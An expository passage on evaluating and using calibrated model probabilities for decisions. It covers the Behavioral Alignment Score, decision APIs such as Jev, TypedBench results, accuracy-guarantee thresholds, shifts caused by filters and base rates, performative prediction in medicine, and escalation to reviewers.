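Language models that can decline to answer need a similar measure. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score. A user with threshold t gets 1 from a right answer, 0 if the model abstains, and −t/(1 − t) from a wrong answer, and accepts an answer when the stated confidence s is at least t. Averaging over an even spread of thresholds gives

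- s for a right answer,
- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong answer.

A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 therefore adds 0.9. A wrong answer subtracts 1.40 at a confidence of 0.9 and 3.62 at 0.99. A model that always abstains scores 0.

These are the payoffs used in net benefit, with "the answer is right" as the event, so the score is the average height of a decision curve over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues object to such averages in medicine because the averages hold the value of a true positive fixed while the harm of a false positive varies. In terms of the scaled losses used above, the score weights each threshold c by 1/(1 − c), which gives more weight to users for whom wrong answers are more harmful. The score is 0.62 for model A and 0.55 for model B.

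Wu and colleagues tested 12 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on short factual questions, medical exam questions and competition mathematics. On the factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium were almost equal by the usual measures. Their accuracy was 19.4% and 20.2%, their ECE was 0.681 and 0.688, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. But Llama's Behavioral Alignment Score was −2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral, because more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 1. All 12 models had negative scores on these questions, so a user who followed their confidence would on average have done better to ignore the models. On the medical questions, all 12 scores were positive.

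Isotonic regression raised Llama's score to 0.024. A constant confidence equal to Llama's accuracy would score about 0.020, so recalibration made the confidence harmless but not very useful. Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities and taking the most likely one raised the score to −0.25 without any labelled cases.

Because the score uses a logarithm, one wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate it, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9999 subtracts 8.2, which cancels more than eight right answers. A stated confidence of 100% has to be capped at a lower value, and the result then depends on the cap. Wu and colleagues also found that their score and log loss were highly correlated across models and tasks, so log loss would often give the same ranking.

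### Known, roughly known and unknown costs

A help desk that knows its costs can run its own rule on labelled tickets and add up the losses rather than average over thresholds, as it can with the realised costs in *TypedBench*. If it can review only 50 tickets a day, it should instead count how many errors each model would put among those 50.

If the costs are only roughly known, the average should cover only the plausible thresholds. Flores and colleagues derive a version of the Brier score for a range of thresholds, which takes little extra work to compute. They move each forecast outside the range to the nearest end, compute the squared error, and subtract the part that even perfect forecasts would incur. They tested it on breast cancer risk, where experts recommend preventive treatment above thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One model, trained with a focus on 2%, had the worst ordinary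 Brier score (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for each of the other three) but the best score within the range (0.000545, compared with 0.000662).

A simpler option is to report separate averages for a few bands of thresholds. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) divides the utility that users get from a model's confidence by the utility of perfect confidence. For tool calls by six language models, this ratio averaged 0.28 for thresholds below 1/3 and 0.80 for those above 2/3. The overall average of 0.53 is a poor estimate for users in either band.

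A vendor that knows nothing about its customers' costs can reasonably report the Brier score, with log loss beside it if some customers may face very unequal losses. It should also publish the loss at each threshold, so that each customer can find the loss at its own threshold.

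## Software that acts on a model's probabilities

In autumn 2026 several companies began to sell models that return only probabilities, for programs to act on. The startup TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, on 14 September. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), compares Jev to a function call that takes unstructured text and returns decisions with probabilities. OpenAI released a similar product, the Decisions API, in public beta on 6 October and generally on 22 October. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents it as a tool for the many small choices in a workflow, such as where to route a request. One early customer, the document company Box, uses it to route business documents and sends the less confident cases to reviewers, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

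A help desk would send a decision model the text of a ticket, a question and a list of queues. The model returns a probability for each queue and writes no text. It can also give the probability that a statement is true, or rate a ticket on an ordered scale. Willison (2026) notes in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* that Jev and OpenAI's model both support these three question types and that both vendors charge only for input. Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens and OpenAI's model costs 10 cents.

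The open-weight counterparts, which anyone can download, include Laya, a small model from Convai Innovations; Jared Palmer's Kev, which comes in sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters; and Cloudflare's Clef, which is built on a 27-billion-parameter language model. TypeSafe calls the whole class "System One models".

### What the makers promise

Almeida calls Jev's training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". According to TypeSafe's documentation, outcomes with a probability of 1.0 should occur 100% of the time, though such rates describe groups of predictions, not single answers. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this on short voice-assistant requests, each with five possible intents. Of the 728 Portuguese requests that Jev answered with a probability of 1.00, it got 724 right, or 99.45%. This is consistent with TypeSafe's rounding of Jev's probabilities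 to two decimals, which makes 1.00 mean at least 0.995.

Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. Jev's ECE was 0.020 on the Portuguese requests, 0.076 on news headlines and 0.171 on financial tweets. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no vendor can promise calibration on data it has never seen. Suppose a message has features that are four times as common in spam as in other mail. If half of a company's mail is spam, 80% of such messages are spam, but if a tenth of its mail is spam, 31% are. Jev gives the message the same probability of being spam at both companies. Molas advises users to treat Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples.

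The objection matters less when the text determines the answer. Sharma and colleagues varied the share of angry customers in a set of support tickets from 20% to 80%, and Jev's average probability of anger rose with it from 0.23 to 0.77.

Programmers also have to check which number they are comparing with a threshold. Besides the probabilities, Jev returns a "confidence", which Brom gives as (kp − 1)/(k − 1), where p is the top probability and k the number of options. A probability threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a confidence of 0.875 with five queues and 0.8 with two. A script that applies 0.9 to the confidence field would send more tickets to review than intended.

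### TypedBench

Sharma and colleagues built TypedBench to test decision models on cases whose correct answers follow from a stated rule. Seven programs generate the cases, which include support tickets, possible phishing emails and server logs. For ticket priority, the rule gives 0, 1 or 2 points for urgency, then adds 1 for an angry customer and 1 for a gold or enterprise account. An angry enterprise customer who wants an email address changed gets 1 point for urgency and 1 for each of the other two, for a total of 3. The cases are new, so no model can have learned the answers in training.

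The researchers tested Jev, two versions of Laya and three sizes of Kev. The table gives ECE as a multiple of its chance level, so values up to about 1.5 could be due to chance.

| Question | Jev | Laya (English version) | Kev 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket priority | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Phishing or not | 4.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Type of attack | 1.8 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Urgency of the email | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

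Jev was underconfident on all of these, but overconfident in other tests. When the researchers deleted the customer's account type, two priority levels became equally plausible, and a calibrated model would have split its probability between them. Jev still put an average of 0.89 on one level. When they removed the correct queue from the list of options, its average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.89, so software using a threshold of 0.9 would still send some of those tickets to a wrong queue.

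### When the cheapest action on paper costs more

TypedBench also compares two ways a program can use the same output. The program can take the model's top answer or choose the answer with the lowest expected loss under the model's probabilities. For ticket priority, Sharma and colleagues set a loss of 2 for each level the priority is too low and 1 for each level it is too high. The table gives the loss per 10,000 tickets, which would be 12,120 if every ticket were given priority 2.

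| Model | Median accuracy over wordings | Loss from top answer | Loss from best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.87 | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev 9B | 0.57 | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev 4B | 0.45 | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.38 | 11,924 | 10,802 |
| Laya, English version | 0.34 | 12,740 | 11,840 |
| Kev 0.8B | 0.28 | 13,580 | 9,860 |

The best response doubled the loss from the most accurate model. An invented ticket shows how underconfidence produces this.

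1. Raising a ticket by one level saves 2 if the true priority is higher and wastes 1 if it isn't. It is worthwhile when the chance that the true priority is higher exceeds 1/3.
2. Suppose the model gives priority 2 a probability of 0.60 and priority 3 a probability of 0.40. Leaving the ticket at 2 has an expected loss of 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, and raising it has an expected loss of 0.60. The program raises it.
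3. Suppose the model is underconfident, and priority 2 is right for 95% of such tickets. Leaving them at 2 would lose 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 per ticket, but raising them loses 0.95.

For a weak model, the same forecast may be close to the truth. If priority 2 is right for half of these tickets and priority 3 for the other half, leaving them loses an average of 1.00 per ticket and raising them loses 0.50. The 0.40 forecast is above the 1/3 threshold, which leads to the right choice for the weak model but the wrong one for the strong model.

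Most of the Jev tickets that the rule raised already had the right priority. Jev's mistakes on this question also came from rating some requests as too urgent, so a correction should have lowered priorities. The problem grows with the cost ratio, and at 20 to 1 the rule's loss was 6.5 times that of Jev's top answers. The rule helped the Laya models little, leaving them only slightly better than giving every ticket priority 2.

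Whether the rule helps depends on both the question and the model. When the question was whether a customer was angry, the loss was 3 for missing an angry customer and 0.5 for a false alarm, so the best response was to flag any customer whose probability of being angry was above 0.5/3.5, or 14%. Doing this with the smallest Kev's probabilities lost 3,560 per 10,000 tickets, the same as flagging everybody. Acting on its top answers lost only 70.

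### Flagging 498 emails out of 500

For phishing, a missed attack had a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 1, so the program should flag any email with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being an attack. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, and the program flagged 498 of the 500 emails.

We can infer each method's errors from the published losses. Flagging everything lost 4,860 per 10,000 emails, so 243 of the 500 emails were legitimate. The best response lost 4,820 per 10,000, or 241 in total, because it caught every attack but let through only two legitimate emails. Jev's top answers lost 3,200 per 10,000, or 160 in total, from eight missed attacks and no false alarms. The program therefore avoided the loss of 160 from missed attacks but lost 241 on false alarms.

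This is weaker evidence of harm than the ticket result, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero and, in a repeat with 3,000 new emails, the extra loss came from a single email template. But a filter that flags almost everything is useless whatever the exact loss. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this problem, since Jev's top answers were right for 98.4% of the emails.

Recalibration should help. Sharma and colleagues fitted a temperature of 0.21 to Jev's phishing probabilities, which pushes them much closer to 0 and 1. After that correction, the 4.8% threshold corresponds to about 35% on Jev's original scale, so for fixed costs, moving the threshold to 35% has the same effect as recalibrating. The correction has to be fitted separately for each question. When they used a threshold fitted on the anger question for phishing, Jev's accuracy didn't suffer, but Kev 4B lost 11 percentage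 points and the smallest Kev lost 24.

TypedBench is a limited guide to real traffic because its 500 tickets come from only 15 templates and its labels follow rules more exactly than human judgments do. Brom cites an evaluation on 37 datasets that found Jev well calibrated. A company that adds up losses on its own labelled cases should therefore compare choosing the best response to the model's probabilities with acting on its top answer and with taking the single best action in every case.

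### Promising a level of accuracy

Some organisations have no table of losses but have promised a level of accuracy, such as sending at least 95% of the tickets they route without review to the right queue. They want the lowest confidence threshold that keeps this promise, because it leaves reviewers the fewest tickets to check.

The obvious way to choose a threshold is to test several on labelled tickets and take the lowest one where at least 95% of the accepted tickets are right. Brom calls this the point rule. Observed accuracy at that threshold only just reaches the target, so the true accuracy is also close to 95%. Chance is about as likely to have made the observed figure too high as too low, so accuracy on new tickets falls below 95% about half the time. This happens only when the model must reject some tickets to reach the target. If it is right on 97% of all tickets, it can route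 every ticket and still comfortably meet the 95% target.

Learn then Test, a procedure developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, asks for stronger evidence. It starts from the highest threshold and works down.

1. Count the accepted tickets and the errors among them.
2. Calculate the chance of so few errors if the true accuracy were exactly 95%.
3. If that chance is 5% or less, the threshold passes. Go on to the next lower one.
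4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

Here is the procedure on 600 invented tickets.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed accuracy | Chance of so few errors at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 7 | 97.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 14 | 96.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 500 | 25 | 95.0% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 36 | 94.0% | 89% |

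The point rule gives a threshold of 0.85, which routes 500 tickets. Learn then Test gives 0.95, which routes 300. It rejects 0.90 because the lower confidence limit for accuracy there is 94.6%, which is below the target. A model with that true accuracy would have a 5% chance of making 14 or fewer errors in 400.

The procedure's guarantee comes from stopping at the first failure. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true accuracy is below 95% only if the first such threshold it reaches passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The proof assumes that the user fixed the list of thresholds in advance and that new tickets come from the same population as the labelled ones.

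Guaranteeing a level of accuracy also requires enough data. Even with no errors, a threshold needs 59 accepted tickets to pass at a 95% accuracy target and 299 at a 99% target. If no threshold has enough data to pass, Learn then Test sends every ticket to review.

### An audit of 190 promises

Brom tested both methods on Jev and several versions of Laya. For each combination of model, dataset and target, Brom treated a set of labelled cases as the whole population, drew thousands of calibration samples from it, chose a threshold on each, and checked whether accuracy in the full set met the target. If accuracy missed the target for clearly more than 5% of the samples, the method's guarantee did not hold.

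The point rule broke the promise in 147 of 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test broke it in none. A method that accepts no cases keeps the promise, so the results also have to show how much each method automates. The table gives four of the combinations, each with 1,000 calibration cases.

| Model, language and target | Point rule: failures | Point rule: accepted per 1,000 | Learn then Test: failures | Learn then Test: accepted per 1,000 |
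|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese, 99% | 39% | 848 | 1.4% | 338 |
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese, 99% | 41% | 953 | 1.9% | 851 |
| Laya typed-decisions, English, 95% | 49% | 868 | 3.2% | 811 |
| Jev, English, 95% | 0% | 999 | 0% | 994 |

In the last row, the target wasn't restrictive, and the two methods hardly differed. Jev lost the most automation at 99%, partly because about three quarters of its answers have a rounded probability of 1.00. A threshold can't separate the safer of these answers from the riskier ones.

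Whether the promise is worth this much extra review depends on how bad an error is compared with a review. Brom calculated the trade-off for another method, which uses a lower limit on accuracy instead of the observed accuracy. At a 99% target, this method needed about 14 more reviews than the point rule for each error avoided with the fine-tuned Laya, and 78 to 92 more with Jev. A help desk that considers an error ten times as bad as a review would therefore do better with the point rule. A promise of accuracy makes more sense where a contract or regulator requires it, or where an error would be very serious.

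Brom also called Jev on about 6,000 requests outside the original sample and ran the Laya models on the same requests. Learn then Test's guarantee held in four of six cases. In one of the two failures, the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy was one percentage point lower on the new requests, and a 99% guarantee failed for 30% of the calibration samples.

### A promise made in English

The same requests exist in 52 language versions, or locales, so Brom set a threshold for a 95% target on English and applied it to the other 51. Jev met the target in 8 of those 51, regardless of the method used to set the threshold, even though its ECE was at most 0.030 in every locale.

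Jev's accuracy on accepted English requests was 96.2%, which is 1.2 percentage points above the promised 95%. It missed that target in every locale where accuracy was at least 1.2 points lower than in English. Good calibration didn't prevent this because the threshold was so low that it accepted over 99% of English requests. The many near-certain answers made up for the doubtful ones in English, but other languages had more doubtful ones. If confidence were perfectly calibrated in every language, accepted answers would be right at least 95% of the time in each language with a threshold of 0.95, but more requests would go to review.

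Ordinary typing errors had a similar effect. In Portuguese and English, Jev failed to meet a guarantee set on clean text in 9 of 12 conditions with typos or a mix of typos and missing punctuation.

### A threshold from costs or from data

When the losses are known, the threshold can come from the formula 1 − c/L or from a search on labelled cases. Brom compared the two, measuring cost in reviews per case. When an error cost as much as 10 reviews, they were about equal for Jev, at 0.248 for the formula and 0.234 for the search. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, the searched threshold did much worse for the fine-tuned Laya, at 0.90 compared with 0.59 for the formula.

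At that ratio the threshold should be 0.99, and so few errors occur above it that the search depends on a handful of cases. A different sample would have given a different threshold. The comparison is fragile too, since three extra errors in the 1,000 test cases would be enough to produce the gap of 0.31 per case.

The formula depends on calibration. Laya's multilingual version was overconfident as released, and the formula's threshold gave a cost of 3.04 per case at 100 to 1. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.28, but a single temperature may not fix the extreme end of the scale, where such a threshold lies. For Laya's English version, the cost rose from 0.83 to 1.01 after temperature scaling, although this difference rests on one accepted error before scaling and five after.

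### One threshold for several models

Companies often switch models without changing the rest of their software. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) show why a threshold set for one model may not work for its replacement. They gave 17 fast systems the same inputs and tested them on choosing the next action for an agent, a program that carries out a task step by step. The benchmark has 65,228 records from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and other settings.

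Calibration differed far more between systems than accuracy did. Excluding two models that rarely chose the right action, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 2.6% for Cygnet, a method for reading probabilities out of an existing language model, to 26.6% for Vega-27B. Jev's ECE was 6.8%. OpenAI's model had an ECE of about 10% and was underconfident. The table shows three of the systems.

| System | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
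|---|---|---|---|
| Torchcast-27B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, read out without reasoning | 0.79 | 0.98 | 19.1% |
| Vega-27B | 0.78 | 0.51 | 26.6% |

Suppose a program acts when a model's confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise asks for help. Gemma and Vega are almost equally accurate. Gemma's average confidence is 0.98, so fewer than a tenth of its decisions can be below 0.7, and the program acts on more than half of its errors, however well its confidence ranks them. At least a quarter of Vega's decisions must be below 0.7, and probably many more are, although Vega is right on 78% of its decisions overall. Replacing one model with the other would change both the amount of review and the error rate, and the program would not signal either change.

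Several models can share a cost-based threshold only if each is calibrated on the task. Otherwise, each model needs its own recalibration or threshold. A new version of the same model may also need recalibration or a new threshold, since a rerun of Jev five days after the main test gave the same decision on only 96.3% of 2,783 states.

A suitable confidence threshold can avoid many second requests. Li and colleagues gave Jev generated cases with an ordered list of rules, where the right action depended on four facts. Jev chose the right action in 79.1% of cases. When they asked about each fact separately and included Jev's answers in the question, accuracy rose to 96.8%. Asking again only when the first confidence was below 0.7 gave 93.2%, with a second request in 38% of cases.

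The best result came from a short program that applied the rules to Jev's answers about the facts and chose the right action in 99.6% of cases. The six most accurate systems on the main benchmark had answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the cases where they chose the wrong action. Software can therefore use a decision model to establish the facts and keep the decision rule, including the losses, in code. This works only where somebody can write the rules down. In simulated household tasks, Jev's accuracy rose by 5.3 points when the researchers supplied the relevant facts and by 16.3 points when they stated the next sub-goal.

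## Selection, shift and feedback after calibration

Calibration measured on one population of cases may not hold on another. For example, a threshold set on English requests can fail in other languages. The population can also change within the same task, because filters may remove cases before the decision, the mix of incoming cases may drift, and acting on the forecasts may change the outcomes.

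### A filter between the model and the decision

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found the first of these problems in Microsoft's search advertising system. For each search, a model gives every candidate ad a probability of being relevant. Filters remove some candidates, and the rest go to an auction, where the same score has to pass a quality threshold and affects the ranking. They judged relevance by a written standard instead of by clicks, so they could label ads at every stage, including ads no user saw. In the two regions they studied, ECE was 156 and 185 basis points (1.56 and 1.85 percentage points) at the model's output, and 784 and 809 after the filters. The model was the same throughout, but the highest-scoring ads that remained after filtering were relevant 6 to 24 percentage points less often than their scores implied.

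The same thing can happen at a help desk. Suppose a model gives 1,000 tickets a confidence of 0.92 and picks the right queue for 920 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Before the routing script runs, a self-service tool closes 500 of these tickets, mostly password resets, and the model's pick was right for 495 of them. Of the 500 tickets that remain, 425 have the right pick, or 85%. Their confidence is still 0.92, so a script with a threshold of 0.9 acts on them. With the original losses of 10 for misrouting a ticket and 1 for reviewing it, acting loses an average of 1.5 per ticket, while review would lose 1.

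A calibrated score stays calibrated after a filter exactly when, among cases with the same score, passing the filter is uncorrelated with the outcome. In general, for cases with a given score,

average error after the filter = average error before + Cov(error, passing) / share that passes,

where the error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. The 500 remaining tickets have 35 fewer right picks than their confidence implies, so the covariance is −35/1,000 = −0.035. Half the tickets pass, which gives an average error of −0.07, the difference between 0.85 and 0.92.

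A filter that uses only the score, such as a threshold, always meets the condition. So does a filter that uses only the model's own inputs, provided the score is the true probability given those inputs. The condition fails when the filter uses other information about the outcome. In the example, the tickets at 0.92 mixed a group with 99% accuracy and a group with 85%. The tool removed the first group, which turned previously harmless grouping loss into calibration error.

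Somani and colleagues split the average error after a filter into three parts. The table gives these parts in percentage points for the two regions, with small discrepancies from rounding.

| Part | Source | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | The model was already wrong on average | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Changed mix | The filter changes how common each score is, which gives existing errors more or less weight | +0.2 | −0.1 |
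| Selection within a score | Among cases with similar scores, the filter keeps those with worse (or better) outcomes | −7.5 | −7.0 |
| Total | | −7.3 | −7.8 |

The 100 tickets used earlier to compute ECE show the first two parts. Their confidences implied 85 right picks and there were 81, an inherited error of −4 points. If a filter drops the 20 tickets with the lowest confidence, the other 80 have 67 right picks against an implied 73, an error of −7.5 points. The extra −3.5 points come from the changed mix, because the filter removed underconfident tickets that had offset some of the overconfidence. Recalibrating the model at its output would correct both parts, but not selection within a score, which caused almost all of the error at Microsoft.

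### Recalibrating on the cases that remain

To fix this, they fitted the correction on the ads that survive the filters, using isotonic regression on about 500,000 labelled ads from the week before the test. They applied the correction just before the auction. A 20-day test then randomly assigned 5% of searches in each region to the original or the corrected scores.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
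| ECE before the auction, original scores | 784 | 809 |
| ECE before the auction, corrected scores | 314 | 234 |
| Ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Click-through rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Users returning quickly after a click | −1.2% | −2.4% |

Users saw fewer ads and were more satisfied with them, and revenue didn't change significantly. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the correction improved the decisions as well as the ECE, at least for users. The remaining error is larger than at the model's output. The correction also changes which ads pass the quality threshold, so later stages need their own check, and the company has to refit the correction as its filters change.

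Simulations on two public datasets, one of video recommendations and one of advertising, support the explanation. When the filter and the score used the same features, ECE among the surviving cases was 71 to 97 basis points, about what random selection gave. On one of the datasets, when the filter could also use features withheld from the score, ECE rose to 685 or 768, depending on which cases it favoured. Refitting on the surviving cases reduced it to 70 and 53. (The tickets that a help desk sends to human reviewers are a selected population too.)

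### A change in base rates

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that sends a customer's message to a person whenever its routing model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints. Complaints and other messages each read as they did before, but the model's old forecasts are now wrong.

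Bayes' rule shows how much to adjust the old forecasts. The odds that a particular message is a complaint are the overall odds of a complaint, multiplied by how many times more common that kind of message is among complaints than among other messages. The outage raises the first factor sixfold, from 1/9 to 4/6, but doesn't affect the second, so the bank can correct an old forecast by multiplying its odds by 6.

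| Old forecast of a complaint | Old odds | New odds | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.08 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Messages in the first row go to a person, although the program could now handle them as complaints. The problem in the second row is more serious because the program treats these messages as ordinary with 92% confidence but is right only 66% of the time.

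With more than two classes, the rule multiplies each class's probability by its new rate divided by its old rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits the formula to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker and notes a similar one for two classes in Elkan's work. The bank could also keep the old forecasts and move its thresholds, treating a message as a complaint from 0.60 upwards and as ordinary only below 0.018. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier for the old population is miscalibrated on the new one, so some correction is necessary however good the model was.

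If the bank doesn't know the new rate, it can estimate it without labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) compares several methods. One uses the model's known error rates. If the model flags 80% of complaints and 10% of other messages, and it now flags 38% of all messages, then the share of complaints r satisfies 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.38, so r is 0.4. In a small batch the model might flag only 8%, which would make r negative, so Sipka and colleagues choose the valid rates that make the observed counts most likely. Another method starts with the old rate as its estimate, corrects every forecast to match that estimate, takes the average corrected forecast as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

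In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested 30 medical image tasks, moving from balanced classes to mixes in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the shift, and decision cutoffs tuned on the old mix did not carry over to the new one. Temperature scaling was not enough to correct the calibration error, but adding a constant for each class and fitting with weights for the expected new class rates kept it close to zero. This recalibration needed only an estimate of the new rates, and it reduced the expected cost of decisions by 25% on average compared with no recalibration.

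Base rates mattered less in Iqbal and colleagues' own tests, which simulated shifts by resampling five public datasets. Moderate shifts mostly changed ECE by less than 1.5 percentage points, for Jev and the other models. Jev's ECE on hate speech was already 0.279 without any shift. Because Jev has no known base rate from training, the researchers used its average forecast on unlabelled examples as the old rate. Correcting for the new rates this way lowered its ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254, while recalibrating on labelled examples before the correction lowered it to 0.071. The correction by Bayes' rule assumes that the old forecasts were calibrated, and Jev's forecasts on hate speech were poorly calibrated.

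### A change in the inputs

Resampling keeps the distribution of messages within each class the same, but a real outage might change it. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a check for users who have some new labels. A pure change in base rates leaves AUROC unchanged, so if AUROC has moved by more than chance would explain, something else has changed too.

A shift can break calibration even when no individual ticket has become harder. In the earlier group of tickets with a confidence of 0.92, a fifth were bad (72% right) and the rest were good (97% right). If bad tickets grow to half of the group, accuracy falls to 84.5%. A model that had reported 0.72 and 0.97 separately would still be calibrated. Otherwise, the help desk needs labelled tickets from the new mix to recalibrate. Training can help a language model's calibration carry over to new kinds of question,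 but only partly. The method in *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on two unfamiliar question sets but left visible errors.

### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Acting on a forecast can change the outcome, though sending a ticket to a queue doesn't change whether the pick was right, and carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Researchers call this effect performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a shift in the population caused by the model's own deployment. For example, applicants may rearrange their finances to get a better credit score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a hospital that forecasts which patients will soon be readmitted and steps in to prevent it. If the prevention works, the forecasts look too high.

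The reverse case is more dangerous. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer. It decides to treat those most likely to survive six months, and trains a model on past records to identify them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, which have a worse outlook. The survival rates in this table are invented.

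| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with radiotherapy | 70% | 40% |
| Survival without it | 70% | 20% |
| Forecast from past records | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Action with a threshold of 0.5 | Treat | Don't treat |
| Survival after deployment | 70% | 20% |

The hospital now treats only the patients whom radiotherapy doesn't help. If the two groups are equally large, the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the groups. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful policies raised AUROC even without extreme treatment effects, sometimes by more than 0.1.

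A calibration check would reveal the change, since the model forecasts a survival probability of 0.40 for patients of whom 20% survive. But the usual response to miscalibration is to refit the model on recent data, which would lower the forecast to 0.20. That forecast is correct under the current policy and gives the hospital even more reason to withhold treatment. The refitted model would be calibrated, but patients with fast-growing tumours would still die sooner than they would with treatment.

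### Calibrated before and after

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. The theorem assumes the following:

- One yes/no feature divides the patients into two groups.
- Before deployment, either everyone received the treatment or nobody did.
- The model is calibrated on those past records, and its threshold now gives the two groups different treatment.
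- The mix of patients stays the same.

The two groups have different forecasts, so calibration on past records means that each forecast equals its group's past survival rate. The forecasts don't change at deployment, so they remain calibrated only if each group's survival rate doesn't change either. This happens if the group's treatment stays the same or if changing it doesn't affect survival. In the radiotherapy example, the forecast of 0.40 would have remained correct only if radiotherapy had made no difference to the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours.

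The theorem therefore allows decisions to change, and "useless" is too strong a word for some of these changes. Suppose the hospital instead forecasts death, at 0.30 for slow-growing tumours and 0.60 for fast-growing ones, and treats patients above 0.5. It then withdraws radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, whom the treatment wasn't helping. Survival is the same and the forecasts are calibrated before and after, but those patients no longer suffer the side effects. The theorem leaves out this benefit because it covers only the outcome that the model predicts.

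The assumption of two groups matters too. If several kinds of patient share a forecast, a new policy could help some and harm others by the same amount without affecting calibration. More generally, if the mix of forecasts stays the same and the model is calibrated both before and after the policy, the overall rate of the predicted outcome has not changed. An unchanged rate is not a flaw in the help desk's script, which is meant to reduce losses without changing which picks are right.

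### Forecasts for each action

The hospital mistakenly used a forecast of survival under the old policy to decide between two treatments, when it needed a forecast for each. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same forecast can support opposite choices, depending on how the patients in the training data were treated. Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who received minimal treatment, heavy treatment may extend the patient's life. If it learned from patients who received the heaviest treatment, palliative care is the better choice. In the paper's simulations, one wrong belief about how those patients were treated could make a rational doctor's decisions worse with the model than without it, even though the model itself was sound.

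*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that repeatedly recalibrates a model as the population reacts to it, keeping a chosen measure of risk within limits throughout. Whether this protects patients depends on the measure, since the refitted radiotherapy model would satisfy a limit on prediction error alone.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment, or the difference between those outcomes. Building one requires data from large randomised trials, or past records that include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. To find out whether a model helps, they would randomly give some caregivers access to it and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They criticise American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI for focusing monitoring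 on predictive performance, which can improve while patients do worse.

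## Escalating uncertain cases to human review

In most of the examples so far, sending a ticket to review had a fixed loss of 1 and the reviewer was always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, run out of time and struggle with some of the same cases as the model. These limits affect which cases a program should escalate, that is, pass to a person or a stronger model instead of acting on the model's answer.

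The help desk's 0.9 threshold is an example of the reject rule, which *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) traces to C. K. Chow. The rule assigns a fixed penalty to every rejected case, regardless of what happens to it afterwards.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Lonkar's rule for fallible reviewers subtracts their error rate from the threshold. If the help desk's reviewers send 15% of escalated tickets to the wrong queue, a review has an expected loss of 2.5 and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

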